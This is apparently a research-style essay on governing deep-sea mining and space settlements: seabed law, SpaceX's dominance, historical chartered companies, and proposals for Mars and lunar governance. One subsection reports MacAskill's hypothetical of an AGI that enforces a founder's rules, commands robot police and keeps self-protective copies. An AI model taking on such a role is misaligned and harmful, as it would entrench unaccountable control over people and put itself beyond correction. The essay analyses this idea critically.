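| Rules for commercial mining | Still in draft in 2025 | In force, revised in January 2026 |
| Who must respect the miner's exclusive right | All parties to the convention | Other Americans, and companies from any state with a matching arrangement |

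The authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, objected in 2025 that nobody may mine the Area without the authority's consent and that this rule binds every state, including those outside the convention. That July, the authority's council ordered an inquiry into whether its contractors were meeting their obligations. The United States argues that mining the deep seabed is a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, and that a country cannot lose that freedom through a treaty it refused to join. It has a respectable legal case, because a state that persistently objects to a new rule of customary law is generally not bound by it, and Washington has objected since the 1980s.

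The authority's case is stronger in practice. The convention forbids its parties to recognise any right to minerals taken from the Area outside its system, and nearly every trading nation is a party. These include Switzerland, where Allseas, the owner of The Metals Company's mining ship, is based, and Japan, where the company has worked with a smelter. A company can pick its regulator, but its contractors, ports and customers remain under the laws of their own countries, much as the *Satoshi* still depended on insurers. An American permit also would not stop a Chinese company that holds a contract with the authority from working the same patch of seabed.

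If the United States grants the permit and buyers accept the metal anyway, founders will conclude that one powerful government's approval is enough. That would also matter for space, because American law on space resources likewise relies on national permission for activity in a place no state owns.

### What the high seas treaty covers

While the two mining regimes competed, a new agreement on marine life beyond national waters, usually called the high seas treaty, came into force on 17 January 2026. It had 83 parties that day, according to IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, and 89 by May, according to LSE's *What was the need for the BBNJ Agreement*. The United States has signed but not ratified it. Many of the treaty's institutions and procedures do not exist yet, because the parties are not due to hold their first conference until around January 2027.

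The treaty applies to the high seas and the Area. It lets the parties create protected areas, requires them to assess the environmental effects of planned activities, and makes them share the benefits of genetic material from marine organisms. The parties also promise to help poorer countries with research and technology. The treaty leaves mining to the Seabed Authority, shipping to the International Maritime Organization, and the management of fish stocks to existing fisheries bodies. World Fishing's *High Seas Treaty enters into force* describes it as a new layer on top of these arrangements. The treaty has no rules on who may live at sea or how they should be governed.

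The treaty could still apply to a seastead as a source of pollution. For example, a platform for 500 people, 300 nautical miles from land, might be registered in a country that has joined the treaty. That country would have to examine the plan if its effects might be more than minor or temporary, and the sewage of 500 people would probably meet that threshold. If the country had reason to expect substantial pollution or serious harm to marine life, it would have to carry out a full assessment, publish it and consider comments from other states. But the country would decide whether to allow the platform, and no international body could overrule it.

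A founder could try to avoid even this duty by registering in a country that has not joined the treaty. That might not work if the company building the platform came from a member country, because the duty covers activities under a member's "jurisdiction or control". Protected areas could be a bigger obstacle if members banned fixed structures in them, though a ban would bind only members.

### Thiel returns to the sea

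Peter Thiel returned to investing in ocean ventures in May 2026, when he led a $140 million investment in Panthalassa, an Oregon company that plans to run AI computers on floating platforms powered by waves. Fortune (2026) reported that the deal valued the company at close to $1 billion. Other backers include Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, and Max Levchin, who co-founded PayPal with Thiel, according to Energy Digital's *Panthalassa*. "Panthalassa has opened the ocean frontier," Thiel said. The round was more than a hundred times what he reportedly gave the Seasteading Institute, though other investors supplied part of it.

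Each platform is a steel structure 85 metres tall, mostly under water. As it bobs, the waves push water through a turbine that powers the computers. ITPro's *Panthalassa has opened the ocean frontier* reported that the company wants to deploy the platforms in the North Pacific and is using the money to finish a pilot factory near Portland. The platforms would send their results ashore through Starlink, according to Construction Digital's *US Start-up Raises US$140m for Wave-Powered Data Centres*, so Thiel's venture would depend on Musk's satellites.

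The attraction, as with SpaceX's computers in orbit, is plentiful energy away from crowded power grids. Thiel once wanted to put people at sea to get them away from governments, but Panthalassa, the sea venture that has attracted substantial investment, is developing platforms that are meant to run by themselves and have no room for anyone to live aboard. Its work may still help founders who hope to settle the ocean, by making large structures on the high seas cheaper and bringing maintenance ships out to them regularly.

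## Whether early private control could become permanent

OceanGate's way of running things ended when the company stopped operating, within weeks of losing the *Titan*, but a company that founded a settlement might set up an arrangement that outlived everyone involved. Some philosophers worry about lock-in, where an institution, set of values or distribution of power becomes very hard to change for a very long time. They write mostly about advanced AI, but space matters to their argument because the first to arrive might take resources that nobody else could win back.

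### The lock-in argument

The philosopher William MacAskill popularized the idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). His examples of attempts by rulers to wipe out rival beliefs range from the medieval crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in France, to the purges of Stalin and Pol Pot. Those regimes all eventually fell, so a skeptic could conclude that control never lasts.

MacAskill answers skeptics of permanent control in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops. He argues that past rulers lost control because they died, could not choose the next generation's values, and had no institution that would reliably carry out their wishes after their deaths, and that new technology could remove all three limits.

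He takes his definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, a study by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. An event locks something in if that thing's long-run outcome was quite uncertain before the event and much less uncertain afterwards. Suppose a charter gave the founder's company all the land around the first Mars settlement and made it very likely that the company's successors would still own it in 500 years. The charter would lock in that ownership even if the settlement changed its government every decade.

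In *Space governance*, a profile for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Fin Moorhouse applied the idea to settlement. He pointed to the US Constitution, which a few people wrote for a small country and still shapes a much larger one. A settlement's founding document and the precedents that private companies set might have as much influence. In the next essay of his series, *How to make the future better*, MacAskill warned that a "single country or company" could turn a temporary lead in technology into permanent superiority by taking unowned resources in the solar system.

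Moorhouse concedes that later decisions might undo the effects of anything people do now, especially if serious settlement is a long way off. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, names lock-in as a weak point in his own case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

For a founder to gain permanent control of a settlement in this way, five things would have to happen:

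1. One company controls transport to the settlement.
2. The company uses that control to decide who lives there.
3. The first arrivals take the best sites and write the rules.
4. Later arrivals cannot overturn those rules.
5. The arrangement outlives the founder.

If each of the five steps had a 50 percent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 3 percent. These figures are only illustrative, but each step needs its own evidence because the probabilities multiply.

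### SpaceX's share of launches and satellites

*Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026) compares SpaceX with the old trading companies. The paper puts SpaceX's share of all mass sent to orbit at under 10 percent in 2014 and nearly 80 percent in 2025. Its share of American mass sent to orbit was 94 percent. SpaceX has close to 10,000 satellites in orbit, more than all other operators combined, and plans 42,000.

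They trace SpaceX's lead to Starlink. A reusable rocket pays off only if it flies often, and for decades there were too few customers to fill the flights. SpaceX created its own demand by building a satellite network, which took up 72 percent of its launches in 2025. Frequent flights made launching cheaper, so SpaceX could put up more satellites, which earned money for better rockets.

SpaceX's 80 percent share of the mass sent to orbit overstates its control over others' access to space, because it includes SpaceX's own Starlink satellites. If Starlink makes up the same share of SpaceX's mass as of its launches, then of every 100 tonnes sent to orbit, SpaceX carried about 22 tonnes that were not its own satellites, and all other rockets carried 20. Excluding Starlink, SpaceX's share would be only a little over half. China also launches its own payloads, mostly on the rockets of one state-owned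 company, so SpaceX could not stop Chinese settlers from reaching space by refusing to carry them.

Mars is different because no other company or country has a ship comparable to Starship. If SpaceX gets people there at all, it could easily have a monopoly on passenger flights for the first decade or two. Keeping the monopoly for a century would be much harder. SpaceX went from under a tenth of the launch market to four fifths of it in only 11 years, and a rival might rise as fast. Marcuzzi and Terzi put SpaceX about ten years ahead of its competitors. Blue Origin's record fits that estimate, since the company first landed an orbital booster in November 2025, almost ten years after SpaceX did.

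### Starlink in Ukraine and Brazil

Governments already have some experience of depending on SpaceX. The company switched on Starlink in Ukraine within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, and the Ukrainian army came to rely on it. That September, Ukraine asked for coverage around Russian-occupied Crimea so that it could attack the Russian fleet with naval drones. Musk refused, and later wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched off coverage there, but later corrected himself and said it had never been on. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered a cut in coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

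Musk had good reasons to fear escalation, but a businessman was deciding how far Ukraine's military could fight. He later said he would have switched on Starlink coverage in Crimea if the American president had ordered it. In 2023 the Pentagon began paying for Starlink in Ukraine under a contract, so the service no longer depended on Musk's goodwill alone.

Brazil had much more power over the company. In August 2024 Musk's social network X was refusing to block accounts that the Supreme Court had ordered it to block. Justice Alexandre de Moraes froze Starlink's Brazilian bank accounts to secure fines that X owed, then ordered internet providers to block X. Starlink said it would not block X until its accounts were unfrozen, but gave in within days. In September the court took about $3.3 million from the two companies' accounts. Critics objected, with some justification, that Starlink had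 different shareholders from X and had not incurred the fines.

Brazil had more leverage over SpaceX than Ukraine did. Brazil could get by without Starlink, which had customers, a licence and money to lose there. Ukraine depended on Starlink in a war for its survival and had nothing that SpaceX needed.

The United States is somewhere in between. In June 2025, during a personal quarrel, President Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's government contracts. Musk replied that he would retire the Dragon capsule, then the only American spacecraft taking crews to the space station, but withdrew the threat within hours. Marcuzzi and Terzi treat the episode as a sign that the government depends on a company it cannot command. Musk's quick reversal suggests that the company depends on the government at least as much.

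A settlement could change that balance. The United States could freeze SpaceX's assets, as Brazil did, but a judge might hesitate if the company were the only supplier of food and spare parts to 10,000 people. The East India Company had similar protection in the banking crisis of 1772, because leading British figures thought its collapse would ruin the empire. When Parliament discussed bringing the company's territories under direct control, nearly a quarter of its members held company shares that would have fallen in value. SpaceX has sold shares to the public since June 2026, so many American voters and legislators may now have a similar reason to treat it leniently.

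### Choosing settlers and sites

A company with the only ships could favour applicants who shared the founder's politics, or refuse passage to relatives of anyone who complained. This would work best on the first generation, because the company would not have chosen the children born in the settlement. In colonial Massachusetts, only male full church members could vote, but fewer of the founders' children and grandchildren became full members. The rule lasted about 60 years, until a royal charter of 1691 replaced it with a property requirement.

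The advantage of arriving first depends on where people settle. An early lunar settlement could occupy nearly all of the few peaks with almost constant sunlight. Mars has about as much surface as Earth has land, and ice in many places, so latecomers could build elsewhere. They would still save a great deal by building near the first settlement's landing pads, power plant and hospital, and the owner could make them accept its rules in exchange for using these facilities.

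Some early claims also need constant upkeep. Marcuzzi and Terzi note that Starlink is filling low orbits and radio frequencies that later companies will want. But each satellite lasts only about five years, so SpaceX would soon lose those orbits if it stopped launching.

Energy from the Sun is a much larger resource than land. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers a country so far ahead in technology that it has 90 percent of the world economy. Other countries would normally catch up once there was little left to invent. But if every country had meanwhile taken a share of the solar system's energy in proportion to its wealth, the leader would keep 90 percent of the energy even after losing its technological lead, without having to attack anyone. Davidson leaves open whether a country could also take more than its proportional share,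 for example 90 percent of the energy with only 60 percent of the economy.

The EA Forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that a small head start could be decisive. It describes machines that mine asteroids, build solar panels around the Sun and use the power to build more. After four years, the first builder would have about 80 times its original area of panels. A rival that started then would need $40 billion to match the first builder's initial investment of $500 million.

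Readers of the post raised good objections. One said that rivals with the same technology were unlikely to wait four years, since all of them would be racing to expand their economies. Another thought today's space industry was as far from such machines as a medieval blacksmith from a modern factory. No company has yet mined an asteroid, so the head start matters only if someone first invents nearly everything the plan requires.

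### Whether later arrivals could overturn the rules

A self-sufficient settlement would be largely beyond governments' reach, but the company could no longer control it by withholding supplies. A founder who wanted permanent control would therefore need a local means of keeping it, such as ownership of the air supply, an armed police force or machines that enforced the rules.

Many colonies on Earth broke away from their founders. The American Colonization Society, a private group, began settling free black Americans on the West African coast in 1822 and governed the colony of Liberia through officials it appointed. The settlers declared independence in 1847, but they and their descendants, a small minority in a mostly indigenous population, dominated the government until a coup in 1980. A revolt on Mars might likewise remove SpaceX and leave the first settlers' families in charge of the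 land and the air.

Newcomers with their own ships could avoid the first settlement's rules unless someone stopped them from coming. In Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), Moorhouse examined whether someone who had already left Earth could keep everyone else from following by filling low orbits with debris, and found this harder than it sounds. A departing rocket crosses the crowded zone in about eight minutes, and he estimates that debris now ends about one such launch in two million. Even if the debris became 500,000 times as dangerous, about 78 percent of launches would still get through.

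Moorhouse worried more about fine particles released on purpose, though shielding might stop them too. Discussing the work in *Could space debris block access to outer space*, he called debris "much less of a big deal" than it had first seemed, but thought there could be better ways to block launches.

MacAskill's Forethought essay suggests that defence could be far easier than conquest across the much greater distances between star systems. If so, whoever claimed a system first could keep it indefinitely. A "finders keepers" rule would reward whoever was most powerful when expansion began, and an auction would reward whoever was richest. This reasoning does not apply to Mars, where an attacker could arrive within months and a sealed habitat would be easy to wreck. If attack is easier than defence, as Deudney's warnings about war suggest, early control would be less permanent but more dangerous.

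### The arithmetic of persistence

Suppose a settlement's order, meaning its rulers and basic rules, has the same chance p of falling each year. Its chance of lasting t years is then

(1 − p)^t

| Yearly chance of overthrow | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
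| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A political order with a 1 percent chance of ending each year seems secure to the people living under it, but it almost certainly won't last a thousand years. Arriving first therefore wouldn't make private control permanent unless something also kept the yearly risk extremely low for centuries.

The company-states did not keep control permanently. The Dutch East India Company lasted 193 years before the state nationalised it in 1795. The British company lasted 258 years before the government took over its territories in 1858, and the Hudson's Bay Company lasted 199 years before it gave up its lands in 1869. The average is about 217 years, which suggests a yearly risk of losing control of just under half a percent and about a 1 percent chance of keeping it for a thousand years. Even that chance is generous, because these were among the most successful chartered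 companies.

Marcuzzi and Terzi point out that the companies' property systems and legal precedents outlasted the companies themselves, in many cases by a long time. Similarly, a company on Mars might go bankrupt while its land register stayed in force.

Founders also die, and their heirs may care less about Mars. Musk's voting control would pass to people who might quarrel, sell their shares or give in to shareholders who wanted dividends. This makes lasting control harder, though families can keep control of a company for a long time. The Ford family still has 40 percent of the votes at the carmaker Henry Ford founded in 1903.

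The risk in the table is constant, but rulers would try to reduce it. If they succeeded, they would reach what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. If each stage had a 90 percent chance of success, seven stages would cover 1,270 years, and the leaders would have a 48 percent chance of getting through them all.

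### An AI that enforces the founder's rules

MacAskill's main candidate for keeping the risk low is artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. A ruler would train an AGI with the goal of enforcing a constitution, then put it in command of the police and military robots. Copies in several places would protect it from destruction. Officials could reload the original version to check whether the working system's goals had drifted as it learned. MacAskill compares this to raising the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means.

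AI enforcement would suit a sealed settlement unusually well. Software would probably already run the air, the doors and the power, so an AI could enforce many rules without robots. A few thousand residents would also be easier to watch than a nation. SpaceX owns an AI company, so it would not need an outside supplier.

Nobody can yet train an AI system and be sure it will keep the same goal for decades. A founder who got the training slightly wrong might lock in rules that no one, including the founder, wanted. The computers running the AI would also need replacement parts, so the settlement would have to make its own chips before the founder's order could survive a break with Earth.

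The Forethought essay describes several other ways control could become permanent. A ruler might live indefinitely, through medicine or as a digital copy, and MacAskill asks readers to imagine Stalin filling the Politburo with copies of himself. Rulers might design AI citizens, and perhaps choose the preferences of human children, so that nobody wanted to rebel. Zealots might alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their beliefs. And once people had invented nearly everything, new technology would no longer displace established powers. None of this is possible today, but MacAskill expects AI to speed up the necessary research enormously. The danger of permanent private control on Mars therefore depends much more on progress in AI than in rockets.

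### Whether state control would be safer

A state is better placed than a company to dominate everyone else. In his Forethought post, Davidson considers it plausible but unlikely that one company could outgrow the rest of the world economy. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, then more than half of the world's factories, machines and other physical capital.

He generously imagined a company that starts with $1 trillion of this capital, while everyone else has $400 trillion. The company would overtake them after nine doublings, when it would have $512 trillion. If a competitor would match its AI in nine months, its factories would have to double every month to get there first. He estimated that doubling would take about a year soon after AGI, though he later thought faster growth was more plausible. Governments would have strong reasons to intervene before the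 company completed the nine doublings. SpaceX is nowhere near such a monopoly, and it rents computers to Anthropic, a competitor in AI.

A leading country would start with far more factories than a company, and would also have tax revenue and an army. Davidson thinks such a country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had more than half of the world economy and kept its technology from spreading. The second condition is harder for a country to meet than for a company, because a country's firms compete to sell abroad, while a company can decide not to sell.

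Voters can remove a democratic government but not Musk, so a democratic state would be a safer founder of a settlement. This protects settlers only if they can vote or if voters on Earth take an interest in them. An authoritarian state offers no such protection. If it also had an AI that could enforce its rules, it would be more dangerous than any company, because no government would have authority over it.

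A company backed by a state might be harder to dislodge than either would be alone. The government would give the founder military protection and in return gain a foothold on territory it is not allowed to claim. Marcuzzi and Terzi describe a paradox in which rivalry with China gives the US government a reason to protect SpaceX's dominance, even though that dominance could one day weaken the government's authority.

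Government rules meant to stop early private control from becoming permanent could themselves be hard to change. The 80,000 Hours profile raises the possibility that pushing for rules now would lock in worse ones than people could write later, when they knew more about life in space. This concern applies more to detailed, permanent rules than to temporary ones.

Taking a settlement away from a company does not by itself give its residents control. Britain ended the East India Company's rule in 1858, then governed India directly for another 89 years.

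## Proposals for governing settlements

Proposals for governing settlements set out early which powers belong to the settlers, their home state and other countries, to avoid replacing one distant ruler with another, as Britain did in India. Jacob Haqq-Misra, of the Blue Marble Space Institute of Science in Seattle, wrote or co-wrote four of them, all about Mars. The first would have cut Mars off from Earth almost entirely, and the later ones are much more modest.

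### Freeing Mars from Earth

*The Transformative Value of Liberating Mars* (Haqq-Misra, 2014) proposes five rules for governments to adopt before anyone lands on Mars. People who moved there permanently would give up their citizenship on Earth and could not acquire wealth on Earth. Nobody on Earth could trade with Mars or interfere in its development. Scientists could still explore and share research. Only Martians could own land or decide how to use it, and whatever settlers brought would belong to Mars permanently.

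Haqq-Misra gave the example of a SpaceX crew that reached Mars first. Under his proposal, SpaceX would lose its equipment and all control over the crew. If a Chinese crew came next, the two crews would divide the land and ice between themselves, and neither SpaceX nor China could intervene. Starlink's contract also calls Mars a free planet, but it rejects only the authority of governments, whereas Haqq-Misra's proposal would reject SpaceX's authority too.

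Every government able to reach Mars would have to agree, because one that stayed out could send settlers under its own control. Haqq-Misra expected governments and companies that had invested heavily in rockets to dislike the idea. They would also have to keep paying to supply the settlers, who would depend on food from Earth for years and could accept it only as a gift.

Haqq-Misra argued against letting sponsors build successful settlements first and freeing them later, as critics might suggest, because Earth's interests would be very hard to remove once established. That is a good argument against waiting, but it leaves open who would pay. He later came closer to the critics' view. In *Can a Referendum Solve Problems of Shared Sovereignty on Mars?*, Zhu and Haqq-Misra (2025) thought an altruistic benefactor might make an independent Mars feasible but expected short-term interests to dominate.

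The plan would also leave settlers without outside courts. If the SpaceX crew's commander seized the oxygen plant, the other settlers could not appeal to anyone on Earth.

### Limited claims under shared rules

Bruhns and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *A Pragmatic Approach to Sovereignty on Mars*, assumed that companies and governments would settle Mars for their own reasons. They concluded from the failure of the Moon Agreement and the fight over seabed mining that powerful countries would reject any strong central authority or compulsory profit sharing.

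Their scheme starts with parks where nobody may settle. Scientists and other experts from around the world would choose them, perhaps starting from a list of seven that Cockell and a colleague drew up. Each settlement could then claim exclusive rights to the resources around it, perhaps within 100 kilometres, without claiming sovereignty. Outsiders could cross, land in or even live in this zone, but not mine there. The host country's law would apply to everyone inside a station, while people outdoors would remain under the law of their own countries.

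Bruhns and Haqq-Misra propose a Mars Secretariat with little power, which would keep legal records and mediate disputes. If diplomacy failed, representatives of settlements not involved in the dispute would form a temporary tribunal. Bruhns and Haqq-Misra included the tribunal because of a case in which an Australian court ruled against a Japanese company that had hunted whales in Antarctic waters claimed by Australia. Japan did not recognise the claim, and nobody enforced the ruling.

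A circle with a radius of 100 kilometres covers about 31,400 square kilometres, slightly more than Belgium. Mars has about 4,600 times that area, so one such claim would leave plenty for others. But a company could found many settlements, so Bruhns and Haqq-Misra would limit the share of the planet that any one owner could claim. The limit would be set only after settlement had begun, and only settlements already on Mars could make joint agreements, so a dominant company might help to set its own limit. It could also nominate tribunal members on behalf of any of its settlements that were not involved in a case.

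Lawyers could object that an exclusive right to everything useful in an area the size of Belgium amounts to appropriation by use, which Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids. Bruhns and Haqq-Misra answer that settlers would claim resources, not territory. They also suggest amending Article II to forbid use or occupation only when it is "to the exclusion of other nations". But their zones would exclude other nations from the resources, so the amendment could weaken the scheme's legal position.

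### From supervision to independence

Settlers could also gain power gradually. *The legal aspects of outer space settlers and settlements*, published in The Space Review, describes a settlement that starts under the law of the country that authorizes it. As the settlement grows, that country hands it control of local matters, much as federal countries leave most domestic government to their states. This requires national laws that allow it, but no new treaty.

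Zhu and Haqq-Misra examined how votes might settle disputes over these powers. In Quebec, almost 60 percent of voters rejected sovereignty in 1980, and it lost again in 1995 by about one percentage point. Canada later recognised the Québécois as a nation within a united Canada, and the province stayed. In 2017 Catalonia's leaders held a referendum that Spain's constitution did not allow. Spain sent in the police, and the leaders announced 90 percent support for independence. Zhu and Haqq-Misra conclude that a host country should state, before the first launch, when it would accept a vote for autonomy or independence.

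Settlements would also gain powers in stages. For example, a settlement could gain the right to adjust local taxes after its oxygen system had worked reliably for ten years. A vote might also move part of a shared settlement from one country's jurisdiction to another's, though both countries would have to agree. Campaigners in eastern Oregon hope to move their counties into Idaho in a similar way.

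Canada's example is less clear-cut than Zhu and Haqq-Misra suggest. Canada passed its law on secession referendums in 2000, after both of Quebec's votes, and the law requires a "clear majority" without giving a number. Quebec's law sets the threshold at 50 percent plus one. A settlement's charter would have to specify the majority, the wording of the question and who could vote. If only people with current work contracts counted as residents, the company could choose the voters by hiring and firing.

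The host country might refuse to give up what it had paid for. Zhu and Haqq-Misra reply that partial self-government would reduce the demand for secession. Refusal could also be dangerous. Soldiers would need months to arrive, so the host might use sanctions or cyberattacks instead, and either could kill people in a sealed habitat.

A settlement that wanted full independence would normally have to meet the four criteria of the Montevideo Convention of 1933: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. Territory is the hardest, because no existing state can give the settlement land on Mars. According to The Space Review's article, a new state would not be a party to the Outer Space Treaty, so it could claim land itself and then offer to join the treaty if other countries recognised its claim. This may not work if the ban on territorial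 claims has become customary law, which would bind new states too.

Independence could also strengthen a dominant company. If the company controlled the new government, that government could grant it title to the land, which no state on Earth can lawfully do. The article would require the new state to make land available to individuals, but it names nobody who could enforce this. Supervising states would do better to require free elections and a choice of landlords before independence, since they would have much less influence afterwards.

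### Lessons from the telegraph and the post

In *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars*, Ferguson and Haqq-Misra (2026) ask how rival settlements could live near each other, leaving each settlement's internal politics aside. Their models are the International Telecommunication Union, which 20 European states founded in 1865 to connect their telegraph networks, and the Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874. The telegraph network was more useful to every member if its rivals joined. Members refused to base the telegraph union in Paris, where France might have dominated it, and chose Switzerland.

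Ferguson and Haqq-Misra divide the rules for Mars into two layers. The "Survival Layer" covers standards that every settlement must follow, such as radio frequencies, distress signals and connectors for emergency air supplies. If one settlement used the same frequency to land a ship that another was using for a spacewalk, people could die. The "Operational Layer" covers trade, mining and internal politics, where settlements could cooperate if they wished. Governments would agree on the survival standards before anyone left Earth and could make them a condition of companies' licences.

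There would be no police to enforce shared technical standards. Neighbours would cut off a settlement that used the wrong frequencies, and one with incompatible connectors could not receive emergency air. Ferguson and Haqq-Misra expect even a dominant settlement to cooperate, because it would need others to adopt its standards and might lack skills that newcomers had. But a company with the only ships could set the standards itself and require newcomers to buy its equipment.

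The history of radio suggests a better answer to that problem. The Marconi company, which led the early market for radio at sea, restricted its operators from communicating with stations that used rival equipment. At conferences between 1903 and 1912, governments agreed to require stations to exchange messages whatever equipment they used. They could make the company comply because its coastal stations stood on their territory. A company's stations on Mars would not be on any country's territory, but governments could still put pressure on the company through its offices, launch sites and customers on Earth.

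The postal union shows the limits of cooperation. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave because the union's rates made it cheap to send parcels there from China, and the threat helped it renegotiate the rates. Leaving a system of shared safety standards on Mars would be far more dangerous. But Ferguson and Haqq-Misra concede that cooperation could collapse once settlements no longer needed each other. By then the settlements would also need Earth less, so governments there would find them harder to control.

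### Measures that could start now

In 2025 the Open Lunar Foundation, a non-profit that works on lunar policy, launched the Lunar Ledger, a public register of activity on the Moon, with ispace, Firefly, Astrolab and JAOPS as partners. According to the foundation's *The Moon*, published in November 2026, the ledger should let everyone see where an operator has drawn a perimeter and why. Operators can join without waiting for a treaty.

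The foundation takes its approach from the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied Swiss pastures, Japanese village forests and Spanish irrigation canals that communities had managed for centuries without privatizing them or handing them to the state. These communities agreed on boundaries and on how to make decisions, monitor use and settle disputes. The ledger provides only monitoring. A company that wants to keep others out can leave its plans off the ledger, or publish its perimeter and defend it. Still, a public ledger would make it harder for a company to invent a safety reason for excluding a rival after the rival had applied to land.

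Governments are working more slowly through the UN committee on outer space. *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities* (Riordan, Machoň and Kozák Csajková, 2026) traces the committee's working group on resources to a 2017 Belgian proposal. When Belgium and Greece presented a work plan in 2019, opponents said existing law was sufficient and that a new group could hinder innovation. The committee's legal subcommittee set up the group in 2021. If the full committee accepts the principles the group is drafting, the General Assembly could adopt them as a non-binding resolution. One principle under discussion is that removing a resource is not in itself appropriation.

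States disagree about what should come next. The Space Review describes one proposal for a body to coordinate existing expert groups and another to protect sensitive lunar sites through rules modelled on the Antarctic system. A third would borrow from the new high seas treaty. *Unifying Outer Space* (Li, 2024) proposes putting a single UN agency in charge of lunar mining. This would be a stronger arrangement than the others but much harder to agree on. The Space Review notes that fear of such an agency contributed to the failure of the Moon Agreement.

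Some researchers want lunar industry to stop until rules exist. Pultarova (2026) reported on 20 November, in *Don't turn the moon into the Wild West, scientists warn*, a call for a moratorium on industrial exploitation of the Moon to prevent irreversible damage. In March, Florian Rabitz and two colleagues at Kaunas University of Technology in Lithuania had proposed freezing every lunar activity without a clear scientific purpose while governments wrote rules on safety, environmental assessment and the sharing of benefits (KTU, 2026).

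Antarctica offers a precedent. In 1986 the UN General Assembly called for a moratorium on talks about mining there, but the negotiating states went on to finish a mining convention in 1988. It failed after Australia and France turned against it, although The Strategist's *The Moon’s Artemis Accords are no blueprint for mining Antarctica* credits the UN with stopping the plan. In 1991 the Antarctic Treaty states agreed to ban mining. No company had a mine there, whereas companies and governments have already spent billions of dollars on reaching the Moon.

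A lunar moratorium would need at least the United States and China to join, since either could gain a lead by staying out. It would also need a strict definition of science. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ordered Japan to halt an Antarctic whaling programme that Japan had described as research. A lunar base described as scientific could likewise occupy the best sites throughout the moratorium and be ready to mine when it ended.

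Investors object to early rules because nobody knows yet which kinds of mining will work, and a bad rule could prevent a good project. The Open Lunar Foundation replies that the first arrivals will set precedents unless countries agree on rules beforehand. Both concerns are reasonable. A short rule that states in advance what a company must share, with a date for review, would worry investors much less than the Moon Agreement, which commits countries to deciding later.

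### Who gets to land beside the ice

The first disputes over lunar ice will probably be about access, not the total supply. McDowell (2026), in *No cities on the Moon*, calculated that the roughly one billion tons of water that may lie near the poles would last a million people only about a century, even if they recycled 98 percent of their water as the International Space Station does. At the same rate of use per person, it would last 10,000 people about 10,000 years. But good sites are few, and many missions are heading for the same area. Mehta (2026), in *Can we avoid land-grabs on the Moon through physics and geology*, lists a Chinese lander and an Indo-Japanese rover bound for about 89 degrees south, and several Blue Origin landers bound for sites within a few degrees of there.

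Suppose an American company has built landing pads on the only flat ground beside an icy crater. A Japanese rival asks to land there, and the company refuses, saying the exhaust would spray dust over its equipment. Under the Outer Space Treaty, the rival may visit the crater and Japan can ask the United States for talks, but nobody can order the company to share its pads. The table applies the main proposals, including those written for Mars, to this dispute.

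| Proposal | Who decides | By what rule | If the company ignores the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from Earth | The two groups of settlers | Whatever they agree; the companies have no say | Nobody outside can enforce the agreement |
| Limited claims | Diplomats, then a tribunal of other settlements | The rival may land in the zone but not take ice | The United States would have to act |
| Gradual self-government | The United States, or the settlement once it controls resources | American or local law | American courts can fine the company |
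| Independence | The settlement's own government | Its own law | Local courts; other states can only apply pressure |
| Telecommunication and postal unions | The company, except in emergencies | It must help a ship in distress but need not share ice | Neighbours can stop cooperating with it |
| Moratorium | Governments that have joined | Neither company may mine | Its home state must stop it, if it has joined |
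| UN principles | The United States | Non-binding principles | Other states can complain |

The ledger has no row because it would decide nothing, though it could show whether the company had mentioned dust before the rival applied.

A win for the rival would be least useful under limited claims, because it could land beside the ice but not use it. Such claims also suit the Moon much less well than Mars. A zone with a radius of 100 kilometres around the lunar south pole would reach to about 86.7 degrees south and include both of the sites that Mehta places near 89 degrees. Open Lunar Foundation's *Terrestrial Policy Frameworks Applied at the Lunar South Pole* adds that the comparison with economic zones at sea fails because ice does not replenish itself and the Moon has no coastline from which to measure a zone. If a base counted as a coastline, anyone could create a claim by building a base.

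A referendum might not help the rival either. The voters would be the company's employees and their families, whose jobs could depend on keeping competitors away, and the rival would have no vote.

The most useful rule for the rival comes from Svalbard, an Arctic archipelago where Norway is sovereign but must let citizens of other treaty countries mine on equal terms. Open Lunar Foundation's *Lunar Compass* draws on that treaty to propose equal access to established lunar areas. The company would have to offer the rival landing slots on the same terms it gave itself, subject to genuine safety limits. If the pads cost $30 million a year to run and repay, and the rival made a third of the landings, it could pay $10 million of that. The company would still profit from arriving first, because it could start selling ice years earlier, but it could not use its pads to control the crater.

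Norway enforces the rule in Svalbard, but the Moon has no equivalent authority. The United States could make shared access a condition of the American company's licence and fine the company on Earth if it refused, but it would first have to create a mandatory licence for lunar operations. American officials might prefer to protect their own company, so Japan would need a reciprocal agreement that also required Japanese companies to share. If a Chinese company held the only site, the rule would work only if China joined.
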